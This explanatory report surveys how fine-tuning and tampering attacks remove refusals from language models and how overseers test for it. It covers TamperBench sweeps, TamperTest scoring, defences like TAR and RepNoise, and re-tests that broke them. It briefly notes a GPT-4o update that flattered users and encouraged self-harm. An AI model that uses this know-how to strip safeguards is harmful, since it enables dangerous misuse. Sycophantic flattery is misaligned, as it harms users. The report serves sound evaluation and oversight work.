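# Compute and Access Needed to Test Whether AI Safeguards Survive Fine-Tuning Attacks

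## What fine-tuning attacks are and why overseers test for them

A trained large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a prompt into an answer. The developer sets these weights in stages, first by pretraining the model on an enormous body of general text, then by training it in shorter rounds on smaller sets of examples. The later rounds shape the model's behaviour, including whether it refuses a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack. A fine-tuning attack is another short round of training, meant to remove the refusals or bring out dangerous abilities.

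Fine-tuning attacks can be very cheap, which makes a developer's safety claims harder to check. A model may refuse every dangerous request in the lab but comply with most of them after a little extra training. Asking the model more questions won't show how little training that takes, so someone has to attempt the training and measure the results.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Fine-tuning itself is ordinary business. A company with thousands of good customer-support replies might train a general model on them so that it answers in the house style. Google Cloud, which sells this service for its Gemini models, describes it as adjusting the weights to shrink the difference between the model's predictions and a set of labelled examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write much the same thing as a formula. Call the original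 weights θ and the change to them Δθ. Each of the m training examples has a system prompt s (the standing instructions), a user's message u and a wanted answer a. Fine-tuning then looks for

$$\underset{\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

or in words, the change in weights that makes the wanted answers most probable. The computer gets there in steps, each one a small adjustment based on a batch of examples. Nothing in the formula stands for safety. If the wanted answers are refusals, the model learns to refuse, and if they are helpful replies to dangerous requests, it learns to give those.

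Full fine-tuning can change every weight and takes far more memory than running the model. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) needs less memory than full fine-tuning because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains pairs of much smaller matrices, then adds each pair's product to the original weights. For a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights, which has about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 LoRA trains two 4,096 by 16 matrices with about 131,000 numbers in total, less than one percent as many. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) puts LoRA within reach of a skilled developer with a single server, and full fine-tuning within reach of professional teams.

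A tampering attack weakens a model's safeguards by changing its weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while working on a prompt. Fine-tuning is the main kind, but some tampering involves no training. "Abliteration", for instance, finds the direction in the activations associated with refusing and removes it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that earlier work had never tried this well-known technique on several defences against fine-tuning, because the designers of those defences assumed that an attacker would have to train harmful abilities into the model.

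### Four kinds of safeguard

The most familiar safeguard is refusal training. The developer trains the model on examples of declined requests, or has people rate its answers and trains it towards the ones they prefer. This teaches the model when to withhold knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. Researchers have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can easily undo this training. Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, on 10 harmful examples for less than $0.20. The resulting model followed nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets also weakened the model's refusals, but less.

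Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it. One method reverses the usual training objective on texts about the dangerous subject, so that the model gets worse at predicting them, and trains it normally on other text to preserve its other abilities. Another scrambles the activations in some of the model's layers whenever a prompt is about the subject.

A developer can also filter the training data so that the model never reads the dangerous material. Finally, the developer can run filters outside the model that inspect what users type and what the model answers, and block whatever looks harmful.

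Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering all work through a model's weights, which fine-tuning changes. The amount of change an attacker needs to make varies widely. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a plausible explanation from an earlier paper by Jain and colleagues, that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay intact, so a little further training can bring them back. If so, refusal training and unlearning should be easy to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have consistently undone even the best methods of both kinds within dozens of training steps. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) puts the number of examples needed to reverse such protections at fewer than 100.

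Data filtering keeps harmful material out of a model's training data, so an attacker has to teach the model that material instead of just removing a safeguard. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of such fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues point out that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only make the attack harder. They also doubt that requiring thousands of steps is much of a barrier, since an attack of that length may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. The main obstacle may be finding the right training data, but nobody seems to know yet.

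Filters outside the model protect it only while the developer runs it, because users' requests then go through the developer's servers. Anyone who runs the weights on another machine can leave the filters out, which requires no training or special skill.

### Refusing and not knowing

Tests of safeguards often blur two questions. Does the model still refuse? And does it still lack the dangerous knowledge?

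Whether a model complies with dangerous requests doesn't show whether it can help with them. A model with ordinary refusal training may decline every question about growing a pathogen while knowing all the relevant biology. After a fine-tuning attack, a model may agree to everything but give useless answers, either because it never learned the subject or because the attack damaged it. A grader who counts only compliance would record that model as dangerous. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) guards against this mistake by counting an attack as a success only if the model keeps most of its general ability. All 21 models tested still fell to at least one attack. This criterion excludes models with general damage, but not those that are competent at everything except the dangerous subject, so testers also need questions about that subject.

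The distinction matters most for unlearning, which is supposed to remove knowledge from the model. Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether it does in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They applied unlearning to sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the years of different twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on most of the facts and tested it on the rest. Knowing when a treaty was signed does not help anyone guess the date of an earthquake. So if the model does well on facts that were not in the retraining data, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

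For facts learned in pretraining, the retrained models recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy of a model that had gone through the same retraining without any unlearning. This figure somewhat overstates the attack's success, because random guessing on four-option questions scores 25 percent, but not by enough to change the conclusion that the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge. The conclusion applies to unlearning that leaves the model useful, since Deeb and Roger's main results only allow unlearning to reduce the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent.

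Later work supports this. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes unlearning methods as tending to be either reversible or destructive. With the reversible methods, emphasizing relevant keywords in a prompt recovered much of the "forgotten" material without any training.

A test has to match the developer's claim. If the developer claims only that its model refuses harmful requests, the tester trains against the refusals and counts how many survive. If the developer claims that the model lacks certain knowledge, such as virology methods useful for weapons, the tester also has to try to recover or teach that knowledge and then test the model on it. Even a model that passes could use dangerous information that a user pastes into the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues found with theirs.

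The questions should also be kept apart because, when an attack is certain to remove a model's refusals, the important question is how much harm the model could do without them. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the "safety gap" before they begin training. This gap is the difference in dangerous ability between the model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that it widens as models get larger.

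### When the answer matters

The clearest case is open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can withdraw it. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after an update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that Casper and colleagues list at over 3 million downloads a month. In the same paper, they count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

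The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that most users would never remove a model's safeguards themselves, and the largest frontier models need substantial hardware to run, let alone to train. Tse and colleagues make that point too, but explain that it offers limited reassurance because one capable team can remove a model's safeguards and republish it, and everyone else can download the result.

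Developers have done little of this testing before release. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight family, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning attacks on it before release. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) is a table of eight large developers. Seven had released the weights of at least one model, and the table lists "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for all seven.

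There are signs of more caution. Tse and colleagues call fine-tuning attacks with full access to the weights a necessary step before open release. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of a careful rollout, in which vetted security partners tested the model first, wider access followed, and the weights were released only after the safety evaluations were complete. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.3, co-wrote their framework, so the developer is partly praising its own conduct.

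Whether safeguards survive fine-tuning also matters when a developer sells fine-tuning. Through a fine-tuning API, a customer uploads examples, the developer trains a closed model on them, and the customer uses the altered model without receiving its weights. The developer can keep filters running outside the model, so losing the model's refusals does less harm than in an open-weight release. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's table showed Google offering this service for models up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI for several models including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, and Anthropic only for Claude 3 Haiku, a small, older model. The market has since shrunk. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and its remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

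A closed model's weights can also be stolen. The thief then has the same access an open release would give, and the only safeguards left are those the developer built into the weights, because the outside filters are gone. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at or below level 3 on a five-level scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Defences at that level may stop criminals but could fall short against skilled state hackers. Even a developer that never publishes weights or sells fine-tuning therefore has a reason to test how its model would hold up under attack.

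### Who tests, and from where

Developers can run these tests on their own models, and a few do. Overseers are the outsiders who check the results: regulators, government institutes and independent auditors. Two of the best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which already work together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes scores on a benchmark that tests whether a model can develop a working exploit for a given software vulnerability. Testing a fine-tuning attack is a bigger request than running a benchmark like that, because the overseer needs a model it can train as well as run.

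An overseer can get a fine-tuned model in three ways. The simplest is to buy fine-tuning through the developer's API. The overseer needs no hardware, but the developer decides which models customers can fine-tune and how much of the training they control. When Qi and colleagues attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only training setting they could change was the number of passes through their data.

Or the developer can grant deeper access while keeping the weights on its own servers. Grey-box access is partial and might include custom fine-tuning or the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access is full, so the tester can read activations and gradients (the values that determine which way training moves each weight) and write new training objectives.

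The remaining way is for overseers to train the model on machines they own or rent. They can then run any attack they like, as often as they can afford, without the developer watching. This requires the model's weights, which overseers can download if the model is open-weight. If it is closed, the developer must give them a copy of its most valuable file, which could then be stolen from the overseer as well as from the developer.

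An overseer with a limited budget and limited power to compel anyone would prefer to test models through the API alone. Each test requires a certain number of attempts, amount of computing power, and degree of control over the training. These requirements determine whether the overseer can run the test as a customer, or needs the developer's servers or its own machines.

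## How a tampering test is run

To find out what an attacker could do to a model, a tester tries many versions of an attack and reports the one that worked best. Casper and colleagues point out that there is little infrastructure for this. One of the few public toolkits is TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues built for their comparison of 21 models. With TamperBench, the tester picks a model and an attack type, runs the attack 40 times with different training settings, discards every run that reduced the model's general ability by more than 10 percent, and reports the most harmful run that remains.

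### Picking the models and the attacks

Hossain and colleagues chose open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (weights), most of them from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Some were base models, which had only been through pretraining, and others had also been through later training, known as post-training. A few were copies of Llama 3 8B with added defences from other research groups.

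The tester scores each model before attacking it, because some start out with weak safeguards. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65 out of 1 for harmful compliance before any tampering, so a high score after an attack is weak evidence of how well its safeguards hold.

TamperBench has nine attack types:

- harmful fine-tuning, in one version that changes all the weights and another that uses LoRA
- multilingual fine-tuning, which uses harmful examples in another language
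- jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to give in to a certain kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), in three variants: backdoor, competing objectives and style modulation
- benign fine-tuning on harmless text, again in full and LoRA versions
- an embedding attack, which leaves the weights alone and alters the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model

The test includes benign attacks because ordinary customers can damage a model's refusals without meaning to. Researchers devised jailbreak-tuning to evade the moderation on fine-tuning APIs, but it also works when the attacker already has the model's weights.

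Eight of the nine types involve training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that this emphasis, common in the field, gives an incomplete picture of tamper resistance, because someone running a model on their own machine can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with much less effort than retraining it would take. A tester who leaves out those attacks may pass a safeguard that an attacker can bypass without retraining the model.

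### Forty tries at each attack

Before fine-tuning a model, the tester has to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each step moves the weights), the number of steps, the format in which the model sees the examples and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. Bad choices can make an attack fail. If the learning rate is too low, the model barely changes and keeps refusing, and if it is too high, the model may start producing nonsense. In either case, a careless tester could wrongly conclude that the safeguard survived.

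Hossain and colleagues ran a 40-trial hyperparameter sweep for each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack. In each trial, a search program called Optuna selected settings, the toolkit trained the model with them, and two tests measured how harmful and how capable the resulting model was. Optuna used the scores so far to select the next settings, which usually finds strong attacks faster than trying every combination. With 21 models and eight fine-tuning attacks, the sweeps required 6,720 training runs. The researchers did not sweep the embedding attack, because a single run of it takes several times as much compute as a fine-tuning run.

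Optuna optimizes only for harmfulness, and the tester applies the ability limit only after all 40 trials have finished. Some trials may therefore produce models too damaged to count, leaving fewer than 40 useful attempts.

### Scoring the harmful answers

The harmfulness score, StrongREJECT, came out of a failed replication. An earlier paper had claimed that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic got past GPT-4's safeguards 43 percent of the time. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce this and found that GPT-4 did answer the questions, but mostly with vacuous or incoherent text that gave no usable instructions.

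Their remedy was a set of 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, such as violence and illegal goods, and a grader that looks for useful content. The grader is itself a language model. It records whether the answer is a refusal (r is 1 if so, 0 if not) and rates how convincing (c) and how specific (s) the answer is, each from 1 to 5. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) writes the score in terms of these raw ratings:

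$$S = (1 - r)\,\frac{c + s - 2}{8}$$

A refusal scores 0 whatever the other ratings. An answer that rates 4 for convincingness and 3 for specificity scores 5/8, or about 0.63. A response that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating on both also scores 0. The model's score is the average over the prompts.

Souly and colleagues compared StrongREJECT's scores with those of five hired raters, who judged 1,361 answers on the same 0-to-1 scale. StrongREJECT overstated harmfulness by about 0.01 on average, while a simple search for refusal phrases, which some earlier papers had relied on, overstated it by 0.48.

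That is a good result, but the questions were fairly easy. Souly and colleagues chose prompts that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, partly so that publishing a model's answers would do no damage. A score of 0.9 means that the model will give detailed, plausible help with things it ought to refuse, but it doesn't show whether the model could help with something difficult, like growing a pathogen. The ratings also measure how convincing an answer is, not whether it's right.

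### Why the most harmful run may not count

TamperBench measures general ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) describes it as a harder successor to a popular older exam, with more reasoning questions and ten options per question instead of four. Random guessing scores about 10 percent.

Qwen3-8B scores 59 percent on MMLU-Pro before tampering. Without an ability limit, the tester would keep the model from the most harmful run of full fine-tuning, which scores 18 percent on the same test. It no longer refuses, and its answers to the StrongREJECT prompts look harmful enough to score highly, but it has lost most of the ability that made it worth attacking. With the limit, the tester discards that run and reports a less harmful one whose model is still capable.

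The 10 percent limit is a judgement call and may be too strict. An attacker who wants help with chemistry may not care if the model gets worse at law and history, so the limit could exclude a run that a real attacker would keep. Hossain and colleagues also report results with a 20 percent limit and with no limit.

The limit can also miss damage to a single subject, and Hossain and colleagues have some evidence of this. They found that when an attack cut a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10 percent, scores on four other tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding also fell in at least 79 percent of cases. But scores on two tests closer to the dangerous subjects, one on knowledge relevant to weapons and one on practical biology research, tracked MMLU-Pro poorly. So a tester can't learn much from a model's MMLU-Pro score about whether it can still do biology.

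Sampling also adds error. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) used the full exam of 12,032 questions, while TamperBench uses 560 of them to save time. At 59 percent accuracy, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so a run close to the limit could fall on the wrong side of it by chance.

### What the sweeps found

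For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 while keeping the model's ability within the limit. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most harmful of the nine attacks. The larger models that Hossain and colleagues checked were no more resistant. In sweeps of 30 trials, harmfulness reached 0.86 on a model with 32 billion parameters and 0.93 on one with 70 billion. Two models are a small sample, but these results don't suggest that size alone makes refusals survive tampering.

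Comparisons between models are harder to interpret because StrongREJECT combines a model's willingness to answer with the quality of its answer. After an attack, post-trained models in the Qwen3 family were generally less harmful than their base versions, while those in the Llama 3 family were generally more harmful. The Llama result doesn't show that post-training weakened the safeguards, since the base and post-trained models refused about equally often after the attacks. The post-trained models were more harmful because they wrote better answers. A tester who wants to know about the safeguard therefore has to look at the refusal rate separately.

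The toolkit also includes new implementations of seven published defences: Booster, CRL, CTRL, RSN-Tune, SDD, T-Vaccine and TAR. Most of them looked useful in the small checks that Hossain and colleagues ran to make sure the code worked. A LoRA attack on Llama 2 7B got a harmfulness score of 0.03 with Booster and 0.18 without it. With CTRL, the score on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.58 to 0.37. They found no protection from RSN-Tune, either in their own version or in the original code.

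The Booster check shows how a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. The attack reached only 0.18 on an undefended model, while full sweeps exceeded 0.74 on every model in the comparison. The defences largely failed against those sweeps. Some had also damaged the model before any attack. CTRL and T-Vaccine lowered Llama 3 8B's MMLU-Pro score from about 40 percent to about 8 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for CTRL did similar damage, so CTRL's method may not be the cause.

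Defences also have settings, and a tester who chooses them carelessly can make a defence look weaker than it is. Hossain and colleagues therefore swept the settings of Booster and a variant of TAR, with 30 trials for each. This seems fair, though it adds a second search to a test that already has one.

In an abstract for a 2026 workshop, the team described Triplet, a defence that TamperBench now lists as CRL, as often the most robust and the best at preserving ability. The later version of the study, which trains on more harmful examples and allows longer runs, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about defences in general.

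The study has two limits that matter for overseers. Apart from the two larger checks, its models are small by current standards, and it covers only safeguards that work by refusal. It doesn't test models that never learned the dangerous material, like the filtered ones from O'Brien and colleagues, although the toolkit could test them with suitable questions.

Any sweep finds only the worst behaviour that turns up in the tester's attempts, here 40, and a more skilled or patient attacker might find worse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists rigorously estimating a model's worst-case behaviour under realistic tampering as an unsolved problem. A high harmfulness score is therefore stronger evidence that the safeguards fail than a low score is that they hold.

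### Measuring during the attack

TamperBench tests a model before the attack and again at the end of each run. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) objects that this hides how long a safeguard lasted. A model that stays safe for 400 training steps may look identical at the end to one that becomes unsafe by step 50. The paper's toolkit tests the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack.

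At each stop, t steps into the attack, they calculate a tamper resistance score:

$$\text{TRS}(t) = \text{Safety}(t) \times \text{Capability}(t)$$

Capability is the model's average accuracy on three general exams. Safety here has nothing to do with refusing. It is the share of questions about hazardous biology that the model gets *wrong*, so the test suits claims that a model lacks knowledge. Multiplying the two means that a model can't score well by being safe and useless. The tamper resistance integral, or TRI, is the area under the curve of these scores over an attack of T steps:

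$$\text{TRI} = \int_0^T \text{TRS}(t)\,dt$$

That area could be as large as 500 over 500 steps, but the published values range from 0.145 to 0.358, so they appear to be average scores over the attack, calculated by dividing the area by the number of steps.

The table below shows three invented models. Models A and B have a capability of 0.6 throughout, and their safety falls from 0.7 to 0.3, but A's safety falls only after step 400, while B's has fallen by step 100. Model C has a safety of 0.9 and a capability of only 0.15 throughout.

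| Invented model | Step 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | TRI (divided by 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, late collapse | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.396 |
| B, early collapse | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.204 |
| C, safe but useless | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |

For model A, each of the first four stretches adds 100 × 0.42 = 42 to the area. The last stretch falls from 0.42 to 0.18, an average of 0.30, so it adds 100 × 0.30 = 30. The total is 198, and dividing by 500 gives 0.396. A scores almost twice as high as B, even though both finish in the same state.

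Dahlgren and Muhamed multiply the safety and usefulness scores before averaging over the attack, so that a model scores well only if it is safe and useful at the same time. For example, a model might be safe but useless for half the attack (0.9 and 0.1) and useful but unsafe for the other half (0.1 and 0.9). It would average 0.5 on both measures, and multiplying those averages would give 0.25, but its TRI is 0.09.

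The idea is sound, but the resulting ranking of eleven real models needs to be read with caution. The top two, Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini (0.358) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.334), have no added defence against tampering. An undefended model can score well just by being worse at hazardous biology than at the general exams. The best defended model, a Llama 3 8B trained with a method called LAT, scored 0.321, against 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. Llama 3.1's own score moved by 0.022 when Dahlgren and Muhamed changed only the number of examples per training step, so it's hard to see the 0.005 gap as evidence that LAT does anything here.

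A Llama model defended with TAR, which trains a model against simulated attacks, ranked last with 0.145. Its average safety was 0.917, meaning it got almost 92 percent of the questions wrong. Random guessing on these four-option questions would get 75 percent wrong, so the high safety score probably reflects a broken model rather than an ignorant one, perhaps one that can't answer in the right format. Hossain and colleagues saw this fault in a TAR-defended Llama 3 8B released by TAR's designers, which named no option letter in 22 percent of its answers on MMLU-Pro. When they regraded it with a language model that could recognize answers in other forms, its score rose only from 18 to 24 percent, so it had lost real ability as well.

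TamperTest also has a weakness that TamperBench was built to avoid. Dahlgren and Muhamed varied the training data across four attacks but used only one set of training settings for the main comparison. Averages don't matter to an attacker, who can stop training at whichever step produced the most dangerous model and keep that checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training). For an overseer, the curve is probably more useful than the single number, since it shows roughly when the safeguard gave way. Some of the curves recover for a while after falling, so the last checkpoint isn't always the most dangerous.

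### What the tester has to control

Two runs of the same attack can end differently even with the same settings, because training involves chance. A number called the random seed determines the chance elements, such as the order in which the model sees the examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open-weight models on harmless data, five times for each combination of model and dataset, changing only the seed. They then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each copy fulfilled. In the most extreme case, one copy of a Llama model fulfilled 73 percent and another 82 percent.

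Part of that spread arose because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Fraser and colleagues ran the same test on the same copy five times and got different scores, with more variation after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature, which sets how much randomness goes into choosing each word, made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones. Asking each question only once can also miss rare failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* looks for prompts where the first five answers are all safe and at least one of the next 20 is not.

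When a tester keeps the best of 40 runs, the top score may reflect a lucky training run or a lucky round of questioning. A lucky training run is a real danger because the attacker keeps the model it produced. Luck in questioning is only measurement error, but it tends to inflate the top score, so the sensible fix is to question the winning model again before reporting its score.

The test therefore depends on control over quite a few things, and losing any one of them weakens the result.

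| Step | What the tester must control | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | The exact version, with an untouched copy for every run | Changes in the model look like effects of the attack |
| Attack type | Full fine-tuning, LoRA, other training objectives, direct changes to activations | The safeguard faces only the attacks that someone else allows |
| Training data | The content and number of examples, including harmful ones | A moderation filter blocks the attack, and the safeguard in the weights goes untested |
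| Settings | Learning rate, number of steps, example format, LoRA size | A badly tuned attack makes the safeguard look strong |
| Checkpoints | Saving and testing copies during training | The tester misses when the safeguard failed, or the most harmful copy |
| Repeated runs | The random seed and the number of runs | Luck decides close comparisons |
| Questioning | Temperature, number of answers per prompt, any filters around the model | Rare failures stay hidden, or a filter takes the credit for a refusal |
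| Grading | The same grader and questions before and after, with refusal and ability scored separately | A broken model passes for a safe one, or for a dangerous one |

A tester who downloads the weights controls all of this. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's service, but they could see and control so little of the training that they couldn't compare it directly with the open models. They put those results in an appendix.

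## Why a safeguard that passes one test can fail the next

People who design defences against fine-tuning usually test them too, and outside testers tend to get worse results. Hossain and colleagues relay the observation that research on defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best defences last only several hundred. This gap can arise without any cheating. A designer builds a defence by training the model, and has to assume how far an attacker will move the weights, over how many steps, and on what data. The defence passes if the test is based on the same assumptions.

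### Blocking the attack or spoiling the result

*One Step to the Side* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) sorts fifteen published defences by how they work. Its classification starts from two losses, which are numbers that training reduces. The harmful loss is low when the model readily gives harmful answers, and the capability loss is low when the model is still coherent and useful. A fine-tuning attack succeeds only if both end up low, so a defence can work by keeping either one high.

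Twelve of the fifteen defences target the loss on harmful examples. When an attacker trains on those examples, the gradient is tiny, random or points the wrong way, so the loss doesn't fall. Zloczower and colleagues call this anchoring because the model stays roughly as the defender left it.

CTRAP, SEAM and SDD work by self-destruction instead. The attacker's training does make the model start giving harmful answers, but it also ruins the model's general ability. In SDD, for example, the defender trains the model to respond to harmful prompts with good answers to unrelated questions. The idea is that training this habit away will also damage the model's ability to follow instructions.

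Zloczower and colleagues reduce the fifteen seemingly very different defences to four templates for the loss that the defender trains on. All four add something to ordinary safety training, which also keeps the model useful.

| Template | What the defender adds | Works as long as the attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | Training that keeps the model safe when its weights or activations shift a little in the worst direction | Stays near the released weights | Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning |
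| Information removal | Noise in the activations that harmful prompts produce | Can't rebuild what the noise replaced | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A short simulated attack, with a penalty if it ends badly for the defender | Trains much as the simulation did | TAR, Booster, CTRAP |
| Coupling trap | A link between learning harm and losing ability | Can't learn one without the other | SEAM, SDD |

The look-ahead template is the most general, and Zloczower and colleagues write it as

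$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_h)$$

Here θ is the set of weights that the developer will release, and L_align is the loss from ordinary safety training. SimAttack is a simulated fine-tuning attack that starts from θ, trains on a set of harmful examples, D_h, and produces the attacked weights θ′. R is a penalty that depends on how the attacked model behaves, and λ sets how much that penalty counts relative to L_align. The defender looks for the θ that minimizes the total loss, L_def. A model that behaves perfectly at release can therefore still have a high L_def if a few steps of training make it dangerous.

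The choice of R determines the strategy. If R is high when the attacked model gives harmful answers, the defence is a form of anchoring. CTRAP instead makes R high unless the attacked model has collapsed and answers ordinary conversation with a fixed error token.

### TAR, step by step

The best-known look-ahead defence is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) applied it to Llama 3 8B, mainly to keep knowledge relevant to weapons out of an attacker's reach. The paper measured that knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 four-option questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. The questions cover expert knowledge close to the dangerous material, not the material itself. The undefended model answered 70.5 percent of the biosecurity questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

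TAR begins with an unlearning step, which pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards random vectors. This step alone cut the score to 27.3 percent, but fine-tuning attacks brought it back to an average of 61.6. The look-ahead training comes next. It runs for 750 rounds, and each round goes like this:

1. The defender copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker might. This is SimAttack.
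2. At several points along those 64 steps, the defender tests the attacked copy, θ′, on hazardous text that it hasn't trained on. The penalty R is lowest when the copy spreads its predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary, which means it has no idea what word comes next.
3. The defender calculates the gradient of R at the attacked weights and treats it as if it were the gradient at θ. This is a shortcut, since tracing the effect of θ through all 64 steps would cost too much for a model with billions of weights.
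4. The defender calculates a second gradient at θ itself, which preserves the model's usefulness. It comes from ordinary training on harmless text, with an extra penalty if the activations drift from where they started. This plays the part of L_align.
5. The defender adds the two gradients, counting the one from R four times as heavily in the biosecurity version, and moves θ a small step. The attacked copy goes in the bin.

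With the second step's penalty, which favors evenly spread predictions, the attacker's loss eventually stayed high for all 64 steps of the simulated attack. Tamirisa and colleagues also tried the more obvious approach of making the attacker's own loss as high as possible. The loss shot up in the first few steps, but the attacker quickly recovered.

Two of their other experiments show how much TAR depends on the attacks used in its training. In one, they varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 to 64 steps and found that longer simulations made real attacks take longer to make progress. The protection lasted well beyond 64 steps, but a defender who wanted more of it had to run longer simulations.

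In the other, they looked at an attack that had broken earlier versions of TAR by training on harmless text first and then on hazardous text. When the simulations left out this attack, it brought the biosecurity score back to 58.7 percent. Including a 64-step version held the score to 29.7 percent under 500-step attacks of the same kind. Tamirisa and colleagues present this as good news because designers can patch weak spots, but it also means that TAR looked sound until somebody thought of that attack.

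### Re-running the tests

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, based on tests against 28 attacks. Xiangyu Qi, who had led the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment a year earlier, then checked the claim with another team. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in the biosecurity tests were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same dataset with different settings. The remaining 8 used three other datasets.

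The headline score was also an average over all 28 attacks. LoRA attacks largely broke TAR even in its designers' own tests, but only two of the 28 used LoRA. Suppose the other 26 attacks leave a model at 25 percent and the two LoRA attacks bring it to 65 percent. The average is about 28 percent, which looks like an almost perfect defence, but a real attacker would use LoRA and reach 65 percent.

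Qi and colleagues also re-tested RepNoise, which pushes the model's activations on harmful prompts towards random noise. Its designers had reported that a defended Llama 2 7B still refused over 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. For both defences, Qi and colleagues used the models the designers had released and began with the designers' own code and settings. They first varied the order of the training examples by running each attack with five random seeds, then changed other details.

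| What they changed | TAR (score on hazardous biology) | RepNoise (harmfulness of answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Best run above 60% for all three attacks; the designers had reported two complete failures and one score of about 45% | Best run about equal to the undefended model at two of three learning rates |
| Training code | More stable and successful attacks with a widely used library | As harmful as the undefended model |
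| Learning-rate schedule | Consistent recovery of most of the lost score | Not part of the re-test |
| Harmless training data | Most of the lost score came back | 100 harmless examples largely restored harmful answers |
| Format of the test question | Above 45% instead of about 25%, for an earlier release of the model | Not part of the re-test |

The seed result is the biggest problem for anyone who runs a test only once. Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of working on each run. A single run will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 percent, and the attacker only needs one. RepNoise's code presented the examples in the same order every time, so its designers couldn't have noticed this problem.

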